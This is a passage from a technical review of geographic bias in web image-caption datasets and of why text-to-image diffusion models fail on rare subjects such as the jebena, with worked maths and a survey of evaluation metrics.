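2. **Retrieve.** Software looks up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of place names and their countries.
3. **Predict.** Gemini receives the caption again, now with those ten candidates, and names a country.

They applied it to English captions from Re-LAION, DataComp and CC-12M for 20 everyday things, such as houses, roads, kitchens, beaches and flags, using up to a million image-caption pairs per thing from each dataset. A second model then removed images that didn't show the thing, because a caption with the word "house" may belong to a portrait of the people who live there.

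The researchers tested their method for assigning countries to captions on 5,000 LAION captions that they had labelled by hand. Of the countries the method assigned, 91% were correct (precision), and it found 93% of the countries in the captions (recall). Plain matching against GeoNames found only 28%.

A separate check on poorer countries matters more for the results, because if the method often failed to recognise African or South American towns, those continents would appear rarer in the data than they are. On 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP, including Botswana, Guyana and Yemen, the method had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.91. It may be less accurate on web captions, which are messier than Wikipedia sentences, but its errors seem unlikely to be large enough to explain the gaps below.

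Basu and colleagues chose things that exist almost everywhere and left out food and festivals, which differ between cultures. Neither they nor Udandarao and colleagues set out to count the objects most specific to a culture, so evidence about a subject like the jebena is still mostly indirect.

### Which countries appear

On average across the three English datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 percent of the captions that named a place. South America accounted for 1.8 percent, and Africa, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live, accounted for 3.8 percent.

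The top 15 countries in each dataset accounted for 77.2 percent of the captions matched to a country in Re-LAION, 74.0 percent in DataComp and 70.8 percent in CC-12M. Twelve countries were in the top 15 for all three datasets.

Basu and colleagues also translated Re-LAION captions from four other languages into English and ran the method on them. The table gives each continent's share of the captions that were matched to a location.

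| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp, English | CC-12M, English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 33.6% | 36.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 39.2% | 28.6% | 40.9% | 47.4% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 17.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
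| Africa | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| South America | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 26.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Captions in each language mainly add coverage of the places where people speak it. Spanish captions greatly raise South America's share, but no language in the table does the same for Africa. French, Arabic, Portuguese or Swahili captions might, but the study did not include them. Developers who add multilingual data therefore have to check which languages it contains.

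Regional shares also vary by subject. In Re-LAION, Europe had 60.8 percent of the located captions for houses, North America had 68.8 percent of those for valleys, and Asia had 39.6 percent of those for jewellery. British property listings may explain much of Europe's lead for houses, as one of the published house captions begins "Thumbnail 4 bed detached house for sale".

Because some countries have more houses or coastline than others, Basu and colleagues compared the Re-LAION shares for eight of the 20 things with real-world statistics, such as the number of households, the length of the road network and the length of the coastline. They called a country overrepresented if its share of captions was at least 1.5 times its real share, and underrepresented if it was below two thirds of its real share. On average, 33.8 percent of countries were underrepresented and 32.4 percent were overrepresented.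 The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented. The averages for DataComp were similar, with 31.6 percent of countries underrepresented and 35.1 percent overrepresented.

Some of these reference statistics are rough proxies, such as average elevation for the number of mountains and jewellery exports for jewellery. The number of households is a better proxy for houses, and by that measure 47.5 percent of countries were underrepresented.

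### The link with GDP

A country's nominal GDP, the total size of its economy at market exchange rates, best predicts how often it appears. Basu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 in Re-LAION, 0.81 in DataComp and 0.82 in CC-12M. In Re-LAION, the correlation was much weaker for population (0.26), GDP per person (0.22) and the number of internet users (0.34). Houses were the one exception among the 20 things, with a GDP correlation of only 0.28.

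Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They audited DataComp and CC-12M again, along with English image descriptions from Wikipedia, a set of Reddit posts called RedCaps, and COYO-700M, another collection built from Common Crawl. They used a list of 3,413 country names, nationalities, capitals and selected other cities instead of a language model. A country name in a caption counted for four points, a nationality for three and a city for two. They assigned each caption to the country with the most points and left ties unassigned.

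The rank correlation between a country's share of GDP and its share of captions averaged 0.778 over the five datasets and ranged from 0.735 to 0.823. On its own, GDP share accounted for 61 percent of the variation between countries, tourist arrivals for 35 percent, population for 25 percent, GDP per person for 21 percent and internet use for 11 percent. Adding any one of the other factors to GDP share raised the 61 percent to at most 63 percent.

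Nayeem and Rafiei describe the link as an association and do not claim that GDP causes the pattern. One plausible explanation is that large economies have more shops, hotels, estate agents and newspapers that publish captioned pictures. That would fit the large share of LAION images that come from commercial platforms.

The two audits disagree about the details:

- **The size of the lead.** Nayeem and Rafiei put the top three countries at 26.8 to 37.6 percent of located captions, well below the 48.0 percent that Basu and colleagues found for three countries. The word list probably explains part of the gap. It has no category for American states or small towns, so it would miss many captions that Gemini would assign to the United States or Britain.
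- **The leading country.** The United States came first in four of Nayeem and Rafiei's five datasets, with 13.6 to 21.2 percent. In CC-12M, Iceland led with 10.2 percent, just ahead of the United States with 10.0 percent, whereas Basu and colleagues had the United States and the United Kingdom on top in the same dataset. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that repeated websites or clusters of similar content may have lifted Iceland. Basu and colleagues looked only at captions for 20 things, so a cluster about something else would not have affected their ranking.

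Nayeem and Rafiei's samples also seem to have been small. In the Reddit data, Canada, China and Germany had only two captions each. The study's exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the link with GDP, which held in all five datasets.

A separate comparison of Wikipedia descriptions tested whether language accounts for the pattern. The American share was 20.0 percent in English and 8.5 percent in a balanced sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The ten largest economies still had 53.5 percent of the located descriptions in the non-English sample, and the rank correlation with GDP was 0.744. France, Germany and Japan are themselves among the ten largest economies, which weakens the evidence that the pattern holds outside English. A sample in Hindi, Swahili and Greek would be a harder test.

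### Norway and Mexico

A country can have many pictures in a dataset but little variety among them. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different images in a set. Re-LAION had 715 pictures of roads in Norway and only 274 of roads in Mexico, but the Mexican pictures were more varied, scoring 14.0 to Norway's 8.8. The Norwegian pictures mostly showed roads running through scenery, while the Mexican ones also showed people and cars, and their captions mentioned subjects such as the police and migrants.

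The correlation between a country's number of images and their variety was moderate, averaging 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp across all 20 things. This comparison covers only pairs of country and thing with more than 100 images, so it often excludes the countries with the fewest images.

A high variety score isn't necessarily good. Some of the variety in Mexico's pictures probably comes from news coverage of policing and migration, and a model trained on them could learn grim associations with the country. Norway's pictures vary too little, so a model trained on them might put a fjord or a mountain beside every Norwegian road.

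### What captions reveal about location

The main weakness of all these country profiles is that most captions name no place. Basu and colleagues put the share at 55.1 percent in Re-LAION, 57.6 percent in DataComp, 58.0 percent in CC-12M and 60.3 percent in the other four languages. Within Re-LAION, the share ranged from 12.8 percent for islands to 87.9 percent for toilets. It was 83.0 percent for kitchens, so the country profile for kitchens is based on only about one caption in six.

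The unlocated pictures could change the totals in either direction. An American shop has little reason to write "United States" under a photograph of a kitchen, so the unlocated pictures may come from the United States even more often than the located ones. Or they may include many pictures from countries whose photographers write short captions or captions that software can't locate.

This gap matters most for underspecified prompts. The prompt "a photo of a kitchen" resembles captions that name no place. Images with such captions probably have the most influence on the kitchen a model generates by default, but these audits exclude them.

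Software can't yet reliably identify the countries shown across a whole dataset from the pictures alone. Basu and colleagues tested GeoCLIP, which estimates where a photograph was taken, on images whose captions gave the location. It picked the right country for 40 percent of the house images and 20 percent of the kitchen images, and the right continent for 74 and 50 percent, respectively. They note that larger commercial models do better but would cost too much to run on whole datasets, and there is no reliable record of where web images come from to check the answers against. Girrbach and colleagues used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of people in LAION-400M, but a person's appearance doesn't reveal which country a picture comes from.

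A photograph may come from somewhere other than the place its caption names. Basu and colleagues list "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag" as an example of a caption with a location, but a seller could have photographed that flag in any country. "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary" may be the caption of a manufacturer's stock photograph. Nayeem and Rafiei state that their figures describe references in text, not where a photograph was taken or where its contributor lives.

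The photographer's viewpoint is even harder to determine. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research that found that web images from African countries often reflect Western perspectives instead of local ones. A photograph captioned "village in Kenya" counts toward Kenya's total whether a resident or a tourist took it, although the two would probably have photographed different things.

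## Why a diffusion model fails on a rare subject

A diffusion model fails on a rare subject partly because its training data contains few pictures of it, and partly because of how training uses those pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022, often failed on subjects that its training captions named thousands of times. A person who has seen a dozen photographs of a jebena, the Ethiopian coffee pot, could probably recognise another one.

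### A few hundred draws in a billion

Take an invented dataset of 2 billion training pairs in which 500 pictures show a jebena and 2 million show a teapot. A developer trains on it for 500,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each, which makes about 1.02 billion draws. Multiplying each subject's share of the dataset by the number of draws gives

$$\text{jebena: } \frac{500}{2\times10^9}\times 1.024\times10^9 = 256 \qquad \text{teapot: } \frac{2\times10^6}{2\times10^9}\times 1.024\times10^9 = 1{,}024{,}000$$

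An average training step includes two teapots. A jebena appears about once in 1,950 steps, and between appearances about 4 million other image-caption pairs adjust the same network weights. If the developer shuffles the data and works through it in order, training stops about halfway through the dataset, so roughly half of the 500 jebena photographs are never used.

Each draw has a random timestep, so only about 26 of the 256 jebena draws fall in the noisiest tenth of timesteps, where the caption helps most. Teapots get more than 100,000 draws in that range.

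The average loss barely reflects any of this. Jebenas make up one four-millionth of the pairs, so if the network's error on them doubled from a typical level, the average loss would rise by 0.000025 percent, far less than it varies from one step to the next. The same doubling for teapots would raise it by 0.1 percent. A developer who watched only the loss could not tell whether the model draws jebenas well or can't draw them at all.

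A network that predicted every pair as well as possible would draw jebenas correctly too, so the loss doesn't favour errors on rare subjects. The arithmetic shows only that training pushes the weights weakly towards drawing jebenas correctly, and that other pairs can easily push them elsewhere.

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) reports that a model trained on 31 million text–image pairs generally had larger prediction errors for rare concepts than for common ones. The rare concepts were gramophones, jeeps, submarines and greenfinches, which appeared between 24 and 756 times. The common ones were men, girls, cats and koalas, which appeared between 2,700 and 1.8 million times. Eight concepts are a small sample, and some may be harder to predict for reasons other than rarity.

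### Why the best prediction is an average

Training with squared error has a second consequence. Fix everything the network receives: the noisy picture $z_t$, the timestep $t$ and the text vectors $c$. Many combinations of clean picture and noise could have produced that same input. Let $e$ be the network's output and let $m = \mathbb{E}[\epsilon\,|\,z_t,t,c]$ be the average of the noise over all those combinations. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

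$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon-e\rVert^2\,|\,z_t,t,c\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon-m\rVert^2\,|\,z_t,t,c\big] + \lVert m-e\rVert^2$$

The cross term, $2(m-e)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\epsilon-m\,|\,z_t,t,c]$, is zero because $m$ is the average of $\epsilon$. The network can't change the first part, so it does best by making the second part zero, which means predicting $e=m$. Since $z_t$ is a known mix of clean picture and noise, predicting the average noise amounts to predicting the average clean picture:

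$$\mathbb{E}[z_0\,|\,z_t,t,c] = \frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;m}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Now suppose that the text encoder gives "jebena" and "teapot" the same vectors. The network can't tell which caption it has received, so its best prediction averages over both subjects:

$$m = w\,m_J + (1-w)\,m_T, \qquad w = \frac{n_J\,p_J(z_t)}{n_J\,p_J(z_t)+n_T\,p_T(z_t)}$$

Here $m_J$ and $m_T$ are the best predictions for jebenas and teapots alone, $n_J$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of training pairs, and $p_J(z_t)$ and $p_T(z_t)$ measure how likely adding noise to a picture of each subject is to give $z_t$. When $z_t$ is nearly pure noise, these likelihoods are about equal, so $w$ is close to 500 in 2,000,500, or 0.025 percent, and the prediction is almost entirely the one for teapots even though the prompt contains the word "jebena".

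Two names seldom get exactly the same vectors, so this is a limiting case. If the vectors differ slightly, a large network could learn separate outputs for them with enough examples. With only a few hundred draws, it will probably give similar inputs similar outputs.

The pull towards the common subject can appear even when the labels are distinct. *Imbalance in Balance* tested this with points on a plane instead of pictures. A two-layer network learned to turn random noise into points from either of two groups, with the group's label as its prompt. The network placed both groups correctly when the 10,000 training points were split evenly, but with a 99 to 1 split, its points for the rare group drifted towards the common one. No text encoder was involved, so confusion between names can't have caused the drift. This network is much simpler than an image generator, though, and may share its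 weights between groups more than a larger one has to.

### Names that the text encoder barely separates

It is uncertain how close real encoders come to the limiting case. *MV-RAG* (2025), a study of generating several views of an object, found that for rare objects, CLIP's similarity score with a picture was nearly the same for the detailed name as for the broader category. By this measure, the name of a rare dog breed would differ little from "dog". But the score uses one vector for the whole caption, and the separate word vectors that steer the denoising network may preserve differences that the score misses.

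Rare names also tend to reach the encoder in pieces. Many encoders use byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and builds the others from shorter fragments. *BPE-Dropout* (2019), a study of this method in language processing, notes that only rare words get split. "Teapot" might stay whole while "jebena" becomes "je", "ben" and "a", which also occur in unrelated words. CLIP's encoder reads from left to right, as *TIE* (2026) explains, so the vector for the first fragment contains no information about later ones. The denoising network has to learn what the combination means from the same few hundred draws.

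The clearest measurement of the effect concerns spelling. *Empowering Backbone Models for Visual Text Generation with Input Granularity Control* (2024) tested how well SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, draws written words. The test used common words of five to eight letters, 100 that the encoder splits and 100 that it keeps whole. SDXL got 30 percent of the split words right and 46 percent of the whole ones. However, drawing the letters of a word is a different task from drawing the object it names. Object names that are split are usually also rare, so separating the two effects would require a similar comparison of equally frequent names.

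An ambiguous name can give two subjects identical vectors. If captions use "crane" for both a bird and a machine, the more common meaning dominates the average unless other words, such as "in a marsh", separate them. Species names have this problem too. *BioCLIP* (2023) notes that one common name may refer to several species and one species may have several common names. Latin names are more precise, but general web datasets seldom contain them.

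When a subject has two names, researchers can test whether a model hasn't learned what the subject looks like or just doesn't connect one of the names to it. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a four-engine airliner. Given the name "BAE 146-200", both SDXL and DALL-E 3 drew only two engines. Given "avro rj85", which the paper treats as a more frequent synonym, both drew four. The models had evidently learned what the aircraft looks like, so in this case the problem was the name. The examples in the paper were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often a better-known name would help, and many rare subjects don't have one.

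### Why the wrong picture is usually sharp

The network's first estimate of the clean picture is a blur, because at high noise it averages over a huge number of possibilities. The sampler removes only a little of the noise and then runs the network again on the result. Suppose the picture now faintly shows a round body and a short spout. Teapots are more likely than jebenas to produce such a noisy picture, so $p_T(z_t)$ exceeds $p_J(z_t)$ and the teapot's weight grows further. The range of possibilities shrinks with every step until the network is averaging over pictures that hardly differ, so the final picture is sharp.

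If the network predicted perfectly but "jebena" and "teapot" had identical text vectors, about one picture in 4,000 would show a jebena and the rest would show teapots, all of them sharp. The network also needs little knowledge of the subject to make a sharp picture. At low noise it mainly removes grain from surfaces and edges, and it can learn how clay, metal or feathers look from millions of other pictures.

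Blends probably arise because the model's predictions are imperfect. The network may have learned that "jebena" goes with black clay but not that the pot has a long, narrow neck, so the picture shows a black clay teapot. Actual blur is more likely when the sampler takes too few steps and stops near an early average, or when the whole model is poorly trained. Neither cause of blur is specific to rare subjects in a large model.

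The same process makes these errors hard to notice. The model produces a sharp teapot rather than a blurry picture, so viewers are unlikely to see the mistake unless they already know what a jebena looks like.

### What guidance does to a weak signal

Guidance exaggerates the difference between the prediction with the prompt and the prediction without it. If the prediction for "jebena" is mostly teapot, guidance makes the result a more typical teapot, but it also strengthens any correct features in the prediction, such as the narrow neck. Guidance can therefore help or harm the result, depending on how much the model has learned about the name.

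Uneven data also distorts the prediction without a prompt, because that prediction averages over the whole dataset. In the experiment with points on a plane, *Imbalance in Balance* found that this prediction pointed midway between the two groups when the data was even, and at the common group when the split was 99 to 1. In the same study's image model, the gap between the predictions with and without a prompt was generally larger for rare concepts than for common ones. The same guidance scale therefore changes the prediction more for a rare subject. That should help if the network has learned the name's meaning correctly, but it will amplify the error if the network has learned it wrong. The study did not compare pictures of rare subjects at different guidance scales, so it doesn't show which effect is more common.

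### Half of the pictures of rare classes

The most direct measurements in a large text-to-image model come from Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues' *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023). They counted how often each class in three collections of labelled photographs, including its synonyms, appears in LAION's 2 billion English captions. They then used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of every class, with 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and used existing classifiers to check whether the images showed the right subject.

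| Collection | Mentions in LAION captions | Classes | Pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (mixed objects and animals) | over 1 million | 235 | 97.1% |
| ImageNet | 10,000 to 1 million | 509 | 94.5% |
| ImageNet | under 10,000 | 256 | 52.2% |
| CUB (birds) | 10,000 to 1 million | 22 | 88.2% |
| CUB | under 10,000 | 178 | 52.0% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 10,000 to 1 million | 7 | 79.6% |
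| iNaturalist | under 10,000 | 7,070 | 26.9% |

For the rarest quarter of ImageNet classes, the classifier recognised only about half of the pictures. The failures included the pay phone and the oxygen mask. Samuel and colleagues observe that wrong pictures are especially likely when a closely related subject is common in the training data, which is consistent with the averaging argument.

Classifier errors can't explain most of the gap. On real photographs, the classifiers were right 88.2 percent of the time for ImageNet, 93.1 percent for CUB and 83.8 percent for iNaturalist. However, rare classes differ from common ones in other ways. Many are species that differ from their neighbours only in small details, so a nearly correct picture still counts as wrong. iNaturalist has more than 7,000 species, which leaves room for many such near misses. Caption counts are also rough. The results show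 that rarity and failure are strongly associated, but not how much of the failure rarity causes, because nobody varied the training data.

### Whether only some starting noise works

Samuel and colleagues found these failures puzzling because several thousand pictures should be enough to learn what something looks like. They considered whether training on common subjects had erased what the network learned about rare ones. Their working hypothesis was that the network may still produce a rare subject correctly, but only from some samples of starting noise. A common subject appears during training with so many different noise samples that the network learns to produce it from almost any of them, while a rare subject appears with far fewer.

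Seed selection keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the starting noise until the generated image resembles a few reference photographs. It raised the share of recognised pictures for the rarest ImageNet classes from 52.2 to 76.1 percent. The unchanged network could therefore produce many rare subjects that it usually got wrong.

This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The reference photographs supply information about the subject that the prompt doesn't, and the adjusted noise may carry some of it into the picture. The network might therefore draw the subject correctly without having learned what its name means. The average of 52.2 percent for random noise is also ambiguous. It could mean that each class succeeds half the time or that half of the classes always succeed, and only the first would directly support the hypothesis. Pictures of subjects with just a few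 examples in the captions remained poor even with adjusted noise.

The hypothesis is also compatible with the averaging argument. In the example with identical text vectors and perfect predictions, about one starting noise in 4,000 leads to a jebena if the sampler adds no fresh noise. Text vectors that better distinguished the names would raise that share. The small number of successful starting noises may therefore result from the teapot's dominance and not be a separate cause of failure.

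### Training on deliberately uneven data

Experiments that change the training data can test causes more directly. Most use very small images with category labels, because training a large text-to-image model several times would cost too much.

*Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trained the same type of diffusion model on two versions of CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The original version has 500 pictures in each of 100 categories. In the uneven version, the largest category kept its 500 pictures, the smallest kept five, and the sizes of the others fell steadily in between. The paper also tested two forms of resampling, which shows the model pictures from the smaller categories more often.

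| Training data | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 3.11 | 0.65 |
| Uneven | 7.38 | 0.52 |
| Uneven, all categories drawn equally often | 10.50 | 0.49 |
| Uneven, milder resampling | 9.72 | 0.47 |

The model trained on uneven data produced worse and less varied pictures, especially in the smallest categories. Some were unrecognisable, whereas a large text-to-image model's mistaken pictures are sharp. Others closely resembled training pictures, and with strong guidance the model produced very realistic pictures that almost exactly matched one of its training examples.

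Resampling made the overall results worse, which limits what the sampling example can explain. If the only problem were that training seldom reaches rare pictures, drawing them more often should help. Qin and colleagues don't establish why resampling failed, but showing the model the same five pictures repeatedly gives it no new examples, and it probably memorised them.

The uneven version also had far fewer pictures in total, about 10,800 instead of 50,000, so the damage could come from scarcity as well as imbalance. Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *CORAL*, using CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories. Their uneven version ranged from 5,000 pictures of aeroplanes to 50 of trucks. For comparison, they trained a model on an even set with only 50 pictures per category.

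The model trained on the small, even set produced near-copies of its training pictures, sometimes mirrored, while the model trained on the uneven set mixed features of common categories into the rare ones. Both models were trained on 50 pictures of trucks, so the kind of failure depended on what else was in the data. Rodriguez and colleagues also plotted the network's internal features. Each category's features were scattered when every category had little data, but when the data was uneven, the rare categories' features lay inside the clusters of the common ones.

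This supports the idea that common subjects crowd out rare ones, but the evidence for the overlap comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. Rodriguez and colleagues also added a training term that pushes the categories' features apart. It improved the distance score on the uneven CIFAR-10 from 6.17 to 5.32, which suggests that overlap causes some of the harm. But the term also improved the score on the full, even dataset, from 3.84 to 3.30, so part of the benefit is unrelated to imbalance.

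Some researchers have suspected that the noise causes the problem and replaced its Gaussian distribution with one that produces more extreme values. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) tested such models on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest category was ten times the size of the smallest. These models didn't consistently beat models with Gaussian noise, and a Gaussian model came closest to producing the rare categories as often as it should. Changing the type of noise therefore looks unlikely to solve the problem.

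In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence that imbalanced data alone is not enough to make a model fail. They rendered simple scenes of spheres and cubes and gave the model a separate code for every colour, position or number, so that no two labels could be confused. Some datasets were balanced, and others copied the uneven frequencies of numbers in LAION's captions. The models got colours and positions right more than 90 percent of the time with either kind of data.

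Counting up to ten objects was much harder. Accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 training pictures and recovered at 100,000, largely regardless of how uneven the data was. Counting failed first at the highest numbers. Placing the objects on a fixed grid, which simplifies the scene, helped greatly.

Jeong and colleagues also report that Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, is less accurate at drawing a requested number of objects when that number appears less often in LAION's captions. But large groups are both rarer in captions and harder to draw, and the controlled scenes suggest that difficulty accounts for much of the failure. Rare species and machines may likewise be harder to draw than dogs and cups. The controlled experiment shows that uneven data needn't cause failure when the labels are clear and the subjects are simple. It doesn't show that clean labels would make real rare subjects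 easy, because a jebena is much more complex than a colour in a rendered scene.

### Rare combinations of familiar parts

Models also often fail on rare combinations, such as a banana-shaped car, and a shortage of car or banana pictures can't explain these failures. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on RareBench, a test made of such prompts in which GPT-4o rates how well each picture matches its prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 33.9 out of 100 and SDXL scored 52.0. Two models from 2024, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, scored 57.9 and 61.5.

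*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to "common knowledge bias", meaning that training ties an object to its usual attributes. Given the prompt "a hairy octopus", the model follows the learned link between octopuses and smooth skin. Jiang and colleagues computed the difference between the model's predictions for "a hairy octopus" and "an octopus". When they added an exaggerated version of this difference during sampling, hair appeared, so the network's prediction already contained the right signal, but too weakly. They didn't alter any training data, so they didn't test their assumption that the bias comes from training.

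The text encoder may also be a cause. According to *TIE*, CLIP's encoders often fail to preserve which attribute belongs to which object, so a requested object can be missing from the image or its colour can appear on another object. This could happen even with very common objects.

Jeong and colleagues provide stronger evidence that missing combinations cause failures, because they controlled the training data. They trained a model on every colour, number and position but withheld particular pairings, such as one sphere colour with one cube colour. Accuracy on the withheld pairings fell as they withheld more of them. The model was most accurate on new colour pairings and least accurate on new combinations of colour and position. When they withheld pairs of everyday objects instead, the model often drew only one of the two or replaced one with something else. Rare subjects and confused names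 do not explain these failures, because every part was familiar and had its own clear code.

The distinction affects which remedies can work. Lee and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3's score to 83.1 without retraining, partly by prompt scheduling, which alternates between the rare prompt and a more familiar one during sampling. Such methods depend on the model having already learned the parts, so they are less likely to work for a jebena, whose shape the model may never have learned.

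Diffusion models also have more trouble combining a rare subject with another subject. *Imbalance in Balance* tested this with "piano" and "submarine", which never appeared together in its data. The researchers took a model that had seen neither and trained it for 20,000 steps on 15,000 pictures of one and 150 of the other. On 25 prompts, it combined them correctly 20 percent of the time. When the researchers cut the larger group to 150 as well, the success rate rose to 56 percent, even though the model had fewer pictures. The same change raised the success rate for a second pair, "volcano" and "twins", from 20 to 64 percent.

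The study concludes that the balance of the data matters more than its size. But the number of training steps stayed the same, so after the cut each picture in the smaller group appeared about 50 times as often for the first pair and five times as often for the second. The improvement could come from less competition, more repetition, or both. Extra repetition made the results worse for Qin and colleagues, whose smallest category had five pictures, but it may help with 150 different pictures.

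## How accuracy, diversity and cultural fit are measured

Samuel and colleagues used a classifier to check Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of the rarest ImageNet classes, and it recognised about half of them. Other researchers compare generated pictures with the prompt, with photographs or with one another, or ask people who know the subject to judge them. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The automatic tests tend to be least reliable on rare and culturally specific subjects, because they rely on models trained on much the same web data as the generators.

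### Classifier accuracy

The simplest test generates $N$ pictures $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of a subject $y$, runs a recognition model $h$ on each, and reports the share that the model labels correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)=y]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The classifier's mistakes distort the result. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of correct pictures and 5 percent of wrong ones. If it accepts 48 out of 100 generated pictures, about $(48-5)/(0.90-0.05)\approx 51$ are actually correct. This correction assumes that error rates measured on photographs also hold for generated pictures, which may not be true for blends that no photograph shows, such as a black clay teapot with a jebena's neck.

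A classifier also needs labelled photographs of the subject. To check whether web images showed subjects such as houses and roads, Basu and colleagues compared three recognisers with human labels, using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1. CLIP without further training scored 0.69, a model that answers questions about images scored 0.77, and a classifier they trained on about 500 labelled images per subject scored 0.88. The test covered 20 of the most common subjects on the web. For a less common one, such as a jebena, someone would first have to find and label the photographs.

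### CLIPScore

CLIPScore needs no photographs. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture, $f(x)$, and its vector for the prompt, $g(p)$:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,p)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(p)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(p)\rVert}$$

If vectors had only two numbers, a prompt at (4, 3) and a picture at (3, 4) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while a picture at (0, 5) would score 0.60 against the same prompt. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and real scores are much lower. LAION's builders accepted English captions that scored at least 0.28.

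CLIPScore rises when a picture contains things that CLIP associates with the words in the prompt, whether or not they belong there. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) gives the example of "elephant ant man", an Indonesian hand game like rock-paper-scissors. A culturally wrong picture with elephants got a higher CLIPScore than a better one.

Adding the country to the text doesn't solve the problem. Rege and colleagues tested an earlier method that compares each picture with the sentence "This image is culturally relevant to", followed by a country's name. The method gave a generated picture of a sombrero 0.13 and one of a toquilla, an Ecuadorian straw hat, 0.11. People from the countries concerned rated the sombrero 1.00 and the toquilla 0.17 for cultural representativeness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

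PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are scores from models trained on people's choices between generated pictures. They capture general taste better than CLIPScore does, but the people who made those choices mostly weren't judging whether details such as clothing were right for a particular culture.

### Question-answering scores

TIFA, a widely used score of this type, splits the prompt into questions. A language model writes $M$ questions with expected answers $a_j$, a vision-language model looks at the picture and gives its own answers $\hat a_j$, and the score is the share that match:

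$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\hat a_j=a_j]$$

For the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the questions might be whether the picture shows a bride, a groom and an exchange of vows. A picture with all three scores 3/3. It could still lack the sacred fire and the priest, which *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes as central to the scene. The prompt doesn't mention them because anybody who knows such weddings would expect them.

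VQAScore is the probability that a visual question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. For VIEScore, a vision-language model such as GPT-4o rates the picture and gives a written reason. Both methods can account for expectations that the prompt doesn't state, but only if the model has learned them.

### Similarity to reference photographs

An image encoder can also compare a generated picture with photographs of the subject. The score is the average cosine similarity between the picture's features and those of each photograph, so it does not depend on how well a model encodes the subject's name.

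Image encoders often give too much weight to layout and texture. Rege and colleagues used an encoder called DINOv2 to compare pictures by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with real photographs. It scored their similarity at 0.67 for omurice, a Japanese rice omelette, and 0.62 for chicken biryani. People who compared the same images gave scores of 0.75 and 0.44, a much larger gap. The results also depend on who chose the photographs, because a set of tourist pictures would make a tourist's view the standard.

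### Precision, recall and coverage

Scores for single pictures can't show whether a model draws the same house 100 times. Precision and recall compare a whole set of generated pictures with a set of photographs. Let $R$ be the feature vectors of the photographs and $G$ those of the generated pictures. Around each photograph $r$, draw a ball $B(r)$ that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other photographs. Then

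$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathbb{1}\big[g\text{ lies in some }B(r)\big]$$

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\mathbb{1}\big[B(r)\text{ contains some }g\big]$$

Precision measures realism, and coverage measures how much of the real variety the model reproduces. Recall also measures variety, but it uses balls centred on the generated pictures instead of the photographs. The distance from each generated picture to its nearest generated neighbours sets the size of its ball, and recall is the share of photographs that fall inside at least one ball.

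Coverage and recall can differ greatly. For example, six photographs might lie on a line, with one kind of house at 0, 1 and 2 and another at 10, 11 and 12. With $k=1$, the ball around each photograph has a radius of 1. A model generates pictures at 0.5, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5. All four fall within these balls, so precision is 1. Every photograph of the first kind of house has a generated picture in its ball, but none of the second kind does, so coverage is 3/6. Recall is only 1/6, because the generated pictures are so close together that their own balls are small and contain only the photograph at 1.

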